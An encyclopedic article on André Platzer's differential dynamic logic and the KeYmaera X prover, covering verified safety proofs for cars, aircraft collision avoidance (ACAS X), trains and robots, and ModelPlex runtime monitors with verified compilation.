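# André Platzer's work on provable safety for cyber-physical and learning systems

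## How a safety proof for a computer-controlled machine works (2004–2012)

André Platzer is a logician and computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. He created differential dynamic logic, a formal language for stating and proving that computer-controlled machines such as cars, trains and aircraft stay safe. On his home page, he describes the question behind the work as "how we can trust a computer to control physical processes".

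Platzer earned his diploma in computer science at Karlsruhe in 2004, with a thesis on a logic for object-oriented programs, and his doctorate at the University of Oldenburg in 2008 (Platzer 2022, curriculum vitae). He then taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he rose from assistant to full professor. In 2010 he published *Logical Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, which extended his dissertation and was the first full account of the approach. In *Publications by André Platzer (with abstracts)*, he describes it as the first book to apply logic to hybrid systems. He returned to Karlsruhe in 2022 as an Alexander von Humboldt Professor.

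### Testing and proof

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls physical motion. The software in a self-driving car reads its sensors, sets an acceleration, and then waits a fraction of a second while the car moves. Engineers model such a machine as a hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines discrete steps (the control decisions) with continuous change (the motion). Differential equations describe the motion. For example, p' = v means that the position p changes at the rate v. Formal verification means proving that a model has a stated property, using rules that a computer can check.

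Whether a control decision is safe depends on every state the machine could reach afterwards, as when a car accelerates towards a red light. Platzer (2012) notes in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that one bad test run is good evidence that a design is unsafe. Good test runs are much weaker evidence of safety, because positions and speeds are real numbers, so the machine has infinitely many possible states and tests can sample only finitely many. A proof uses symbols in place of particular numbers, so a single argument covers every position, speed and sequence of decisions in the model.

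A safety proof covers only the model. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with a file for KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that his group built. If someone renames the file for a verified model of a bouncing ball to "car" and runs the proof again, it still succeeds, but it shows nothing about the safety of actual cars. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, because it assumes that the ball loses no speed on impact. Platzer's later work on runtime monitors deals with this gap between model and reality.

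### Programs that contain physics

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, builds on dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt introduced in 1976 for reasoning about ordinary programs. Platzer's main addition was to allow differential equations as ordinary program statements. He calls the resulting notation hybrid programs. In the table, α and β stand for smaller hybrid programs and Q for a condition.

| Statement | Effect |
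|---|---|
| `x := e` | gives x the value of the expression e |
| `x := *` | gives x an arbitrary value |
| `?Q` | continues if Q is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β |
| `α; β` | runs α and then β |
| `α*` | repeats α any number of times, including zero |

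The notation deliberately leaves many choices open. `α ∪ β` does not specify which branch runs, and a differential equation does not specify when the motion stops. This is useful because nobody knows exactly when the car in front will brake, and a model that leaves the moment open covers every moment. It can also simplify the controller. The real software may choose its acceleration based on speed limit, gear and passenger comfort, while the model includes only "accelerate or brake". Modellers can add tests where they want to specify which branch runs. For example, "if Q then α, else β" becomes `(?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`, where ¬ means "not".

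Two operators express claims about hybrid programs. The formula `[α]P` means that P holds after all runs of α, and `⟨α⟩P` means that P holds after some run of α. A safety claim usually has the form `A → [α]P`, which means that if A is true at the start, P is true however α runs. A claim that α can reach a goal has the form `A → ⟨α⟩P`. The operators can also be combined, so `[α]⟨β⟩P` means that whatever α does, β can still reach P. For example, such a formula can state that whatever another driver does, a car can still brake safely.

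A claim about what is true "after all runs" also covers what happens during them, because a differential equation may stop at any moment. A collision halfway through a manoeuvre is the end of some shorter run, and the claim has to hold there too.

Proofs in dL break a program into simpler parts. P holds after all runs of `α ∪ β` exactly when it holds after all runs of α and after all runs of β, so one claim about a choice becomes two claims about simpler programs. `[α; β]P` becomes `[α][β]P`, and `[?Q]P` becomes "if Q, then P". Once no programs are left, the claim is a statement of arithmetic over the real numbers, and the logician Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any such statement. Loops and differential equations are harder to break down.

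### A car in front of a wall

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a car so simplified that its safety proof takes a few lines. The car is at position p on a straight road, and it must keep p > 0. One can imagine a wall at 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly, with immediate effect, and a negative v drives the car towards the wall. The controller runs at least once every T seconds, perhaps sooner. Its part of the model is

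`ctrl = v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)`

It picks any velocity at all, and the model then discards the choice unless the car would still be in front of the wall after T seconds at that velocity. The physical part is

`plant = t := 0; p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T`

where t is a clock that forces the motion to stop, and the controller to take another turn, after at most T seconds. The safety claim is

`T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0`

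or, in words: if the car starts in front of the wall, it is still in front of the wall after any number of control cycles.

Suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall and T is half a second. A velocity of −15 metres per second passes the test, since 10 − 7.5 leaves 2.5 metres. A velocity of −25 fails, since 10 − 12.5 is negative, and the car would reach the wall after 0.4 seconds. The controller might act before then and reverse the car, but in the model it is guaranteed only to act within half a second, so the test must allow for the full half second. If the car does drive at −15 for that long, it can then approach only at less than 5 metres per second, because it is 2.5 metres from the wall. By slowing down in this way at each step, the car can keep approaching forever without reaching the wall.

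The proof uses induction, because checking individual cycles could never cover every possible number of them. Induction needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. Here the invariant is p > 0 together with T > 0, and T never changes. The claim assumes p > 0 at the start. If a cycle begins with the car at a positive position p, the controller chooses a v that satisfies p + T·v > 0, and after t seconds of motion, for some t between 0 and T, the car is at p + t·v. If v is zero or positive, this position is at least p and therefore positive. If v is negative, the car is closest to the wall after the full T seconds, at p + T·v, which the controller's test requires to be positive. Either way the cycle ends with p > 0, so the invariant holds after every cycle.

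The argument holds however long the trip lasts, which Prebet and colleagues count among the main advantages of dL over many methods that compute reachable states step by step. It also holds whichever permitted velocity the controller picks. The test is a control envelope, a rule that permits every action proved safe and lets the controller choose among them, so one proof covers a family of controllers.

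A failed test discards the run, so a controller whose test always fails has no runs, and any claim about what holds after all its runs is trivially true. A modeller can rule this out by using the other operator to prove that some run of `ctrl` exists whenever p > 0. For this car, one always exists, because standing still (v = 0) passes the test.

Platzer also considers a more realistic car, which cannot change its velocity instantly. It is at position x with speed v and must not pass a traffic light at m. Even if it starts short of the light and brakes with deceleration b, it may be going too fast to stop in time. Trying to prove that it always stops produces the missing assumption, v² ≤ 2b(m − x). At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. A controller that may also accelerate at rate A for up to ε seconds before its next decision needs a wider margin. By the same calculation,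 accelerating is safe only if 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv). With A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, the required distance grows to about 54 metres.

For this car, the safety condition x ≤ m no longer works as the loop invariant, because a car one metre short of the light and travelling at 20 metres per second satisfies it but is about to violate it. The invariant has to be the stronger condition about stopping distance. Somebody has to think of that condition, which tends to be harder than the checking that follows.

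### Differential equations without their solutions

The proof for the simple car used the solution of its differential equation, p + t·v. Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, and many of the rest have solutions involving functions such as sine and cosine, which fall outside the arithmetic that Tarski's algorithm can decide. Platzer therefore reasoned from the differential equation itself, which gives the direction of motion at every point and is usually much simpler than its solution.

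His basic tool is the differential invariant, a condition that can be shown to stay true from the rates of change of the quantities in it. For example, a point that moves according to x' = −y and y' = x circles the origin, and its solution involves sine and cosine. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2x·x' + 2y·y'. Substituting the two equations gives 2x·(−y) + 2y·x, which is 0, so a point that starts on the circle x² + y² = 1 stays on it. An inequality such as e ≥ 0 stays true if it holds at the start and the rate of change of e is never negative.

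This resembles induction for loops, where one may assume the invariant while showing that a cycle preserves it. With differential equations, however, that assumption can lead to false conclusions. Platzer's counterexample is the condition −(x − y)² ≥ 0, which is equivalent to x = y, under the equations x' = 1 and y' = y. The left-hand side changes at the rate −2(x − y)(1 − y). If one assumes x = y, this rate is 0 and the condition seems to persist. But a point that starts at x = y = 2 leaves the line x = y at once, because y initially grows twice as fast as x.

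Some conditions stay true only because another condition does. A car that starts at x ≥ 0 with v ≥ 0 and accelerates steadily, with x' = v and v' = 2, keeps x ≥ 0. But the condition x ≥ 0 doesn't rule out a negative v, which would make x decrease. A differential cut supplies the missing fact. One first proves that v ≥ 0 persists, which follows from v' = 2, and then adds v ≥ 0 to the equation as a restriction on where the motion may go. The restriction removes no real behaviour, because the car could never have left that region. Since x' = v is now never negative, one can prove that x ≥ 0 persists too. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that lemmas of this kind can always be removed from proofs in ordinary logic, though the proofs become longer. Platzer proved that differential cuts can't always be removed, because some properties of differential equations have no proof by differential invariants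 without them.

Under the equation x' = −x, x decays towards 0 but stays positive if it starts positive. A cut does not help prove this, because x's rate of change always points towards the forbidden boundary, but a differential ghost does. The ghost is a variable y that the machine does not have, added to the proof with the equation y' = y/2 and a starting value that makes x·y² = 1. The rate of change of x·y² is x'·y² + 2x·y·y', which equals −x·y² + x·y², or 0. So x·y² stays at 1, and since y² cannot be negative, x must be positive. The ghost's equation must have a solution for at least as long as the real one. A ghost with y' = y² starting at 1 goes to infinity after one second, so a proof that used it could fail to cover anything that happens later.

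### What is provable in principle

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. Checking each of dL's rules once establishes that dL is sound. But no sound mechanical proof system for hybrid systems, including dL, can be complete. The formula `⟨x := 0; (x := x + 1)*⟩ x = n` is true exactly when n is one of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so dL can express the arithmetic of whole numbers, and Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no sound mechanical system can prove all the truths of that arithmetic. The same limit applies without loops, because differential equations can also define a copy of the whole numbers, as the points where a sine curve crosses zero.

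Platzer instead proved that dL is complete relative to part of the problem. His 2008 theorem shows that dL can derive every true statement about hybrid systems from true statements about differential equations alone. In *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* (2012), he proved that dL can also derive every such statement from true statements about discrete programs, which contain no differential equations. He summarized the two results as "hybrid = continuous = discrete". In terms of provability, mixing the two kinds of behaviour makes a system no harder to reason about than either kind alone, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

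The 2012 theorem is more surprising because computers approximate continuous motion by small steps, which introduce errors. For the circling point, each step of size h multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the value grows from 1 to about 2.7 after a hundred steps, and any step size, however small, moves the point off the circle. Platzer's axiom therefore uses all sufficiently fine approximations rather than a single one. For conditions that leave some margin, such as x² + y² < 1.1, the true motion always satisfies the condition exactly when, for every time limit, there is a tolerance such that all sufficiently fine approximations stay at least that far from violating it. He then extended the result to conditions that leave no margin.

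Neither theorem yields an automatic verifier, because each assumes a source of truths, about differential equations or about discrete programs, that no algorithm can supply in full. They do guarantee that the rules for combining the parts are complete and that the invariants a proof needs can always be written in dL, though perhaps not in plain real arithmetic. Platzer adds that even where everything is decidable, the computations can be too large to finish, since the time needed to decide real arithmetic can grow doubly exponentially.

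Later results removed the need for such a source for particular kinds of claim. In a 2018 conference paper, which they extended into a journal article in 2020, Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan showed that dL can prove every true invariant of a polynomial differential equation and disprove every false one, provided the invariant is a statement of real arithmetic. Ghosts are essential to the proof. This provides a way to check a proposed invariant but not to find one, and finding one is usually necessary because a machine's starting region and safe region are seldom invariants themselves.

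In *Axiomatization of Compact Initial Value Problems* (2024, published in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2025), Platzer and Qian moved from invariants to a question an engineer would ask, whether motion starting anywhere in a given region stays safe until time T. They cover polynomial differential equations with a closed and bounded starting region and a finite time limit. If the safe region is bounded and excludes its own edge, every true safety claim of this form has a dL proof, and a procedure can construct it. The procedure takes approximate solutions from any numerical solver and proves how far they can stray from the true motion, so nobody has to trust the solver. Dropping the condition about the edge would be hard, because a proof system that was complete for regions including their edges would also give a way to decide whether a trajectory exactly touches a given plane within a time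 limit. That problem was still open for polynomial equations when they wrote.

*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) restricts dL so that claims use strict inequalities (x > 0) and assumptions use weak ones (x ≥ 0). This excludes statements that an arbitrarily small change in a value could make false. Under this restriction, a controller cannot test whether a sensor value exactly equals a target, which no real controller could do either, but it can test whether the value is within 0.1 of the target. For such robust systems, every true claim that some run reaches a goal is provable, including claims about loops and motions with no time limit.

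The result does not extend to claims about all runs of a loop. Putting a loop that counts up from 0 inside the "after all runs" operator makes a statement about every whole number, which brings back the old incompleteness. Abou El Wafa and Platzer therefore exclude loops inside that operator. This rules out the claim about the car and the wall, and any claim that a controller stays safe however long it runs. A person, or a search program with no guarantee of success, still has to find the invariant for these claims.

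## Theorem provers and verified aircraft, trains and robots (2008–2023)

The proof about the car and the wall fits on a page, but proofs about real machines can run to thousands of steps. For these, people use a theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of a logic and rejects any step that breaks them. Platzer's group has released three provers for dL: KeYmaera in 2007, the experimental KeYmaeraD in 2011, and KeYmaera's replacement, KeYmaera X, in 2015. KeYmaera grew out of KeY, a prover for Java programs, and its name is a pun on the Chimera, a hybrid monster in Greek mythology.

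### What the user supplies

A KeYmaera X user writes a text file containing a claim in dL. Mitsch et al. (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, give an example about a car that must never roll backwards. In the notation used above, the claim is

`v ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 → [(drive; {x' = v, v' = a & v ≥ 0})*] v ≥ 0`

where `drive` is a controller that the file defines separately. The user also marks v ≥ 0 as the loop invariant. After that, the single command `auto` starts the proof.

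KeYmaera X breaks the program into parts, looks for invariants of the differential equations, and sends the remaining arithmetic to an outside solver such as Mathematica. This is enough for simple problems, but no algorithm can settle every claim about hybrid systems. In *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*, Mitsch and Platzer (2017) therefore argue that engineers need ways to contribute what they know about the design. Usually they supply an invariant, simplify the arithmetic, or discard assumptions that the proof does not need. Discarding one superfluous formula can make the difference between an answer within a second and no answer within a day, according to Mitsch and Platzer (2020) in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*.

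Users of KeYmaera X guide proofs with short scripts called tactics, which they can edit and rerun when the model changes. KeYmaera had no such scripts, so its users had to repeat long series of mouse clicks after each change, and in large proofs a single step could take an hour. Pegasus, which the group published in 2019, generates candidate invariants for differential equations. It sometimes uses numerical methods that can be wrong, and KeYmaera X checks each candidate by proof.

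### A small trusted kernel

The worst bugs in a theorem prover let it accept false claims. According to KeYmaera's release notes, its developers fixed such a soundness problem in March 2014, which occurred with certain settings of an arithmetic solver.

Such errors can easily arise in proofs about loops. Suppose x starts at 1, a program repeatedly adds 1 to it, and someone tries to prove that x ≤ 2 always holds by using that claim as the invariant. The invariant holds at the start. If the prover wrongly keeps the assumption x = 1 while checking that each repetition preserves the invariant, the check succeeds because 1 + 1 ≤ 2. The prover would then accept a claim that fails after two repetitions. KeYmaera inherited from KeY a mechanism that carries such assumptions along automatically, which is convenient for most rules but unsound for this one. The developers prevented the error with a further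 788 lines of intricate Java code, but a mistake in those lines could also have made the prover accept false claims.

KeYmaera X avoids most of this code through uniform substitution, a proof rule that Alonzo Church introduced for first-order logic and that Platzer adapted to dL in 2015. The axiom for choices, for example, is now just a formula stored as text:

`[a ∪ b]P ↔ [a]P ∧ [b]P`

Here a and b stand for any programs and P for any condition. To apply the axiom to a particular program, the prover might replace a with `x := x + 1`, b with `x' = x` and P with x ≥ 0, everywhere at once. The same code makes the replacements for every axiom and checks that they are allowed. Another axiom, `p → [a]p`, means that a true condition stays true if the program changes nothing that the condition mentions. Replacing p with x = 1 and a with `x := x + 1` would produce a false formula, and the code rejects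 this replacement because the program changes x.

The kernel, where an error could let the prover accept a false claim, therefore needs little more than a list of axioms and the code for substitution. It contains 54 axioms, five proof rules written as formulas, and a few standard rules of logic. About 400 tactics are outside the kernel, so a bad one can waste time or fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false claim. Mitsch and Platzer compare the three provers by lines of code. They count the logic itself as the core, and the kernel as the core plus the parser and the connections to arithmetic solvers.

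| Prover | Core | Kernel | Whole prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera | 105,000 | 136,000 | 182,000 |
| KeYmaeraD | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| KeYmaera X | 2,000 | 7,000 | 64,000 |

These figures exclude the solvers, and a wrong answer from Mathematica about real arithmetic could still invalidate a proof. A small kernel also doesn't guarantee much by itself. KeYmaeraD was tiny, but its users could add false proof rules anywhere in the code, or enter a wrong solution to a differential equation, which the prover would use without checking. KeYmaera X derives solutions to differential equations by proof. Its caution makes it slower, since its tactics are less efficient than KeYmaera's built-in proof search.

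The kernel also depends on the logic being sound. In 2017 Rose Bohrer, then a doctoral student in the project, and colleagues published machine-checked proofs of its soundness. According to Bohrer's *KeYmaera X Verification*, Bohrer wrote the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, while Vincent Rahli, Ivana Vukotic and Marcus Völp wrote one in another proof assistant, Coq. Both proofs cover the theory behind KeYmaera X rather than its program code. The team later extended the Isabelle work into a verified checker for proofs exported from KeYmaera X, which also offers some protection against errors in the code.

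### ACAS X and its advisories

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, an onboard collision avoidance system that dates from the 1970s. ACAS X is a last resort for aircraft already on a collision course. It advises the pilot of the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) on how to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). Its advisories concern only vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

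ACAS X chooses among 16 such advisories by looking up scores in a table. Its designers computed the scores in advance with a probabilistic model that penalizes near collisions heavily. The model also penalizes each advisory slightly, because pilots would not accept constant interruptions. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, which makes a direct proof impractical. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead proved in KeYmaera X under what conditions each advisory is safe, without reference to the table, and then compared the table with those conditions.

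Each condition describes a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory always prevents a near collision. To find it, the team considered the pilot who only just complies. Suppose the ownship climbs at rate v and the advisory demands at least rate u. The FAA expects the pilot to accelerate at a quarter of gravity or more. Writing a for this acceleration, the ownship gains at least

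`v·t + a·t²/2`

in the first t seconds, until it reaches rate u, and from then on its total gain is at least

`u·t − (u − v)²/(2a)`

Every pilot who complies stays on or above this path. The advisory is therefore safe if, at each moment along the path, the intruder is more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below.

For an ownship in level flight that receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, u is 25 feet per second and a is about 8 feet per second squared. The ownship reaches the required rate after about 3 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder is flying level at the ownship's original height, the advisory is safe as long as the two aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally for those 5.6 seconds. This assumes the pilot reacts at once, but the full model allows for a delay, during which the pilot may accelerate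 up or down within a set limit.

The team wrote each condition in two forms. One quantifies over all points on the path, which made the safety proof easier. The other is a list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly for a given encounter. The team proved the two forms equivalent, so it could use the quick form for the comparison without losing the guarantee. The proofs assume that the intruder keeps a constant velocity.

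#### Comparing the conditions with the table

The version of the table the team tested stores scores for 648 billion combinations of distance, height, speed, angle and previous advisory. A ten-node computer cluster checked them in about eight days, and the team tried 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. They called a state a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition but another advisory would have met it.

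They began with the strict condition that an advisory must prevent a near collision even if the pilot follows it forever, and applied it to the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force. About 15 billion were counterexamples. In one of them, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead of the ownship and 600 feet above it. The ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, the intruder is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the distance between them shrinks by 200 feet per second. If both keep to these rates, the ownship climbs past the intruder's height well before they meet and passes about 560 feet above it. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the intruder is only about 30 feet above the ownship when they meet.

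This was a real fault in the design. The ACAS X developers had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and were already correcting it.

Many of the other counterexamples were harmless. To avoid disturbing pilots, ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. The team ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, and later advisories often resolved them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker condition called "safeable". An advisory is safeable if it prevents a near collision for the next few seconds and some later advisory can still keep the aircraft apart for good. In the proof, this means that either the strongest advisory in the same direction would still work from the lowest position the ownship could have reached by then, or the strongest reversal would still work from the highest.

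Between 32 million and 899 million states were counterexamples to this condition, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above the ownship and coming down faster. The table's advisory is for the ownship to maintain its descent. No later advisory can prevent the near collision, because the strongest available descent is 2,500 feet per minute and the ownship is already descending at 2,000. An immediate advisory to climb would have prevented it. The team gave a set of such encounters to the ACAS X developers for testing.

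Not all of these counterexamples are dangerous, since Jeannin and colleagues proved their conditions sufficient for safety but not necessary. The rest of the table is not proved safe either, because the team assumed perfect sensors and checked only the stored states, while ACAS X also interpolates between them. They describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

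### When the other pilot turns too

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is a serious limitation, because the intruder's pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021, published in a journal in 2023), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer modelled the encounter as a hybrid game, a hybrid system in which two players with separate aims make the choices. Platzer had introduced differential game logic (dGL) for such games in 2015. It adds one operator, written ᵈ, to hybrid programs, which gives the choices inside it to the other player. In the ACAS X model, `[α]P` means that the ownship has a strategy that makes P true whatever the intruder does.

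In each round of the game, the ownship receives an advisory from the safe region and picks a vertical acceleration. The intruder then picks its own, and may change it any number of times before the ownship can respond. The model allows this because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The intruder's side also chooses the advisory, so the proof must show that every advisory in the safe region works. If the ownship's side chose it, the proof would show only that at least one does.

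A proof in dGL has to include a winning strategy. Suppose the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c, and the advisory is to climb. The ownship's strategy is to accelerate at a + c, where a is again a quarter of gravity, until it is moving away from the intruder at the required rate, and at c from then on. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards at c, the ownship's acceleration relative to it is at least a during the first phase. Relative to the intruder, the ownship follows the same path as before, so the earlier safe region still applies.

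The strategy works only if the ownship can accelerate at a + c. If the intruder can accelerate at a quarter of gravity, the ownship must be able to accelerate at half of gravity. The study therefore relaxes the restrictions on the intruder without removing them. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no strategy could guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

They proved seven models of increasing difficulty. One lets the intruder change its horizontal approach, but the most realistic models, in which later advisories can correct earlier ones, allow it only vertical manoeuvres. The simplest proof took 163 tactic steps and 18 seconds to check. The two hardest took around 3,000 steps each and between 23 and 30 minutes. Arithmetic took up most of that time in one case and about half in the other.

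### Roundabouts in the air, trains, robots and surgery

ACAS X already existed when Platzer's colleagues analysed it, but in other studies they designed the manoeuvre or controller together with its proof. In 2009, Platzer and Edmund Clarke verified that aircraft can avoid one another by joining a shared circle, like cars at a roundabout. Earlier work had treated simpler roundabout manoeuvres, while this version followed curves that aircraft can actually fly. Differential invariants suit such curves, as they do the circling point described earlier. Later work in KeYmaeraD extended the guarantee to a related manoeuvre with any number of aircraft.

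A train controller must stop a train before the end of its movement authority, the stretch of track the train is allowed to use. Platzer and Jan-David Quesel used KeYmaera to verify that trains do not collide under the cooperation protocol of the European Train Control System. As with the car at the traffic light, attempting the proof also revealed the conditions that the system's design parameters must satisfy, such as how early a train has to start braking.

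Freight trains are harder to model because their brakes work by air pressure, which takes time to travel along the train. In 2022 Aditi Kabra, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer verified controllers for the US Federal Railroad Administration's freight-train model, including slopes, curves, air brakes and resistance to motion. Platzer describes this as the first formal safety proof for that model with all its relevant forces. These forces affect the stopping distance so strongly that designing a controller was itself difficult. A controller that brakes much too early would be safe but useless, so the team also limited how far short of the boundary a train stops. They first verified a more general mathematical model, then used uniform substitution to insert the physical formulas, so they did not have to repeat the proof with every force written out.

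The group proved collision freedom for cars with adaptive cruise control on a highway and for a system that controls cars at an intersection. They also verified the dynamic window approach, a common method in which a ground robot considers only speeds from which it can still stop before an obstacle. KeYmaera X's *Publications* lists a 2017 extension to robot navigation and a 2019 proof for robots that follow a series of waypoints. In 2022, Qin Lin, Mitsch, Platzer and John Dolan tested a related method in a racing-car simulator. Their car could briefly leave the states with a long-term safety guarantee if it stayed safe in the short term and a backup controller could bring it back. It avoided the track boundary and obstacles in their experiments.

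The surgical study concerned a robot for skull-base surgery, whose instrument must stay within boundaries set around the operating area. The researchers used KeYmaeraD to prove that the controller keeps the instrument within any number of these boundaries. Checking each boundary separately would not have been enough, because a movement that stays within one can cross another.

### Extensions of the logic

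Several of these studies needed more than dL itself. Quantified dL handles distributed systems, in which the number of aircraft or boundaries is not fixed in advance. Component-based proofs give each part of a machine a contract, so engineers who replace a part need only prove that the new one meets the same contract. Refinement logic can express that one program does only what another could also do, which lets a safety proof for a general model carry over to a more specific design. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses it to show when a change to a program preserves its safety proof. Its example of a deceptive change is inserting `?x = 0; x := 1`, where nothing else uses x. The inserted code is harmless if it runs once with x at 0, but in a loop the test fails on the second repetition and discards the run. Proofs in constructive game logic must contain a winning strategy,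 whereas other proofs can show that one exists without finding it. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) presents Kaisar, a language for writing these constructive proofs. Liveness proofs show that a machine eventually reaches its goal. They must rule out that progress slows to nothing on the way or that the solution of an equation ceases to exist too soon. Yong Kiam Tan and Platzer found several errors in published liveness arguments when they rederived them in dL. They also developed stability proofs, which show that a machine returns to its intended state after a small disturbance.

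### Teaching and later users

Platzer's textbook *Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) presents the approach to undergraduates, who build models of machines and prove them safe. It accompanied a course at Carnegie Mellon in which students used KeYmaera X. Mitsch and Platzer report that the students learned to use the prover well enough, although almost none had studied logic or cyber-physical systems before. In 2024 Platzer joined nine other computer scientists in arguing that every computer science degree should include formal methods, the family of techniques that includes his work.

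Some of Platzer's collaborators have developed the methods further. Mitsch, who co-wrote much of the work on KeYmaera X, has helped run a yearly comparison of provers for hybrid systems that has included KeYmaera X, HHL Prover and a library for Isabelle. Yanni Kouskoulas of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who took part in the first ACAS X study, later worked with colleagues to develop a verified test of whether a given sequence of manoeuvres could lead to a near collision. Unlike the game models, the test requires the intruder's manoeuvres in advance. Another group has embedded dL in PVS, a general-purpose prover that researchers had already used to verify a different collision avoidance algorithm.

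## Runtime monitors and provably safe reinforcement learning (2014–2019)

The proof about the car and the wall applies to a real car only if the car behaves like the model. Brakes wear out, sensors misread distances, and other drivers do things the modeller assumed they would not. Modellers also simplify on purpose, because a simple model is easier to prove safe. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) acknowledge that "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model, and that no model will ever fit perfectly.

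They check whether the machine's behavior fits the model while the machine is running. ModelPlex, which they introduced in a 2014 conference paper of the same title, derives formulas called monitors from a model already proved safe. The machine's computer evaluates the monitors in every control cycle. As long as they are true, the safety proof applies to the machine's actual behavior.

### What to monitor

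Monitoring the safety condition itself, which for the car is p > 0, detects a violation only once the car has hit the wall. Monitoring the loop invariant is also too late, because once the invariant is false, the proof no longer covers the controller's next decision.

ModelPlex instead compares two successive states and tests whether some run of the model leads from one to the other. Write p, v and t for the values before the controller acts, and p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ for the values afterwards. If the controller also resets the clock, its decision fits the model exactly when this formula is true:

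`⟨v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0); t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`

A car's computer cannot try out the infinitely many velocities that `v := *` allows, so KeYmaera X simplifies the formula in advance, by proof. The only velocity that can match the outcome is v⁺, so v⁺ can replace v in the test. The clock ends at 0, and nothing in the program changes p. What remains is the controller monitor:

`p⁺ = p ∧ p + T·v⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0`

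This is arithmetic on known numbers. The middle condition is the control envelope from the model. The other two catch software that overwrites its own distance measurement or fails to restart the clock. If the controller proposes a velocity that makes the monitor false, the machine instead carries out a default action that has been proved safe, such as standing still. The controller can therefore be unverified software.

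The model monitor also checks the motion. According to the model, a car that has driven at velocity v for t⁺ seconds is at p + v·t⁺, and t⁺ is at most T. If the car starts at 10 metres and drives at −15 metres per second, it should be at 7 metres after 0.2 seconds. A reading of 5 metres means the model is wrong about something, perhaps the road or the motor, and the fallback action starts.

By then it may be too late, so Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which tests before an action starts whether the machine would stay safe until the next cycle even if its motion deviated from the model by some maximum amount. Suppose the car's real velocity can differ from the chosen one by up to 2 metres per second. From 10 metres away, with T at half a second, a choice of −19 passes the controller monitor with half a metre to spare. It fails the prediction monitor because the real velocity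 could be −21, and the car would then reach the wall within the half second. Mitsch and Platzer say that without a known limit to the deviation, no guarantee is possible, and the fallback is only a best effort to limit the damage.

Engineers already used a similar arrangement called Simplex, in which a trusted controller can take over from an untrusted one. Platzer points out that ModelPlex monitors are derived from the verified model, come with proofs of correctness, and check the physics as well as the control decisions. He and Mitsch later extended the method to machines that cannot measure their state exactly, in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018).

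### From monitors to machine code

A monitor is a formula about real numbers, which computers can only approximate, and a programmer could make mistakes translating it into code. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built VeriPhy, a chain of tools that turns a verified model into machine code and preserves the safety guarantee at every step.

KeYmaera X first combines the monitors and the fallback action into a program that surrounds the untrusted controller, and proves that program safe. The next step replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if a distance lies between 5 and 6 centimetres, it is unknown whether it is at least 5.5. The program treats "unknown" as a failure and uses the fallback. The team proved in Isabelle that anything true for the intervals is also true for the real numbers. Finally,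 the tools translate the program into CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, and compile it for ordinary processors.

VeriPhy also loosens the check on the motion, since no real sensor reading matches a predicted position exactly. For a robot that approaches an obstacle at speed v and makes a decision at least every ε seconds, the monitor requires

`d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺)`

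where d⁺ is the measured distance and t⁺ the time since the last decision. The robot may be a little ahead of or behind its predicted position, provided it has room to continue at speed v until the next decision.

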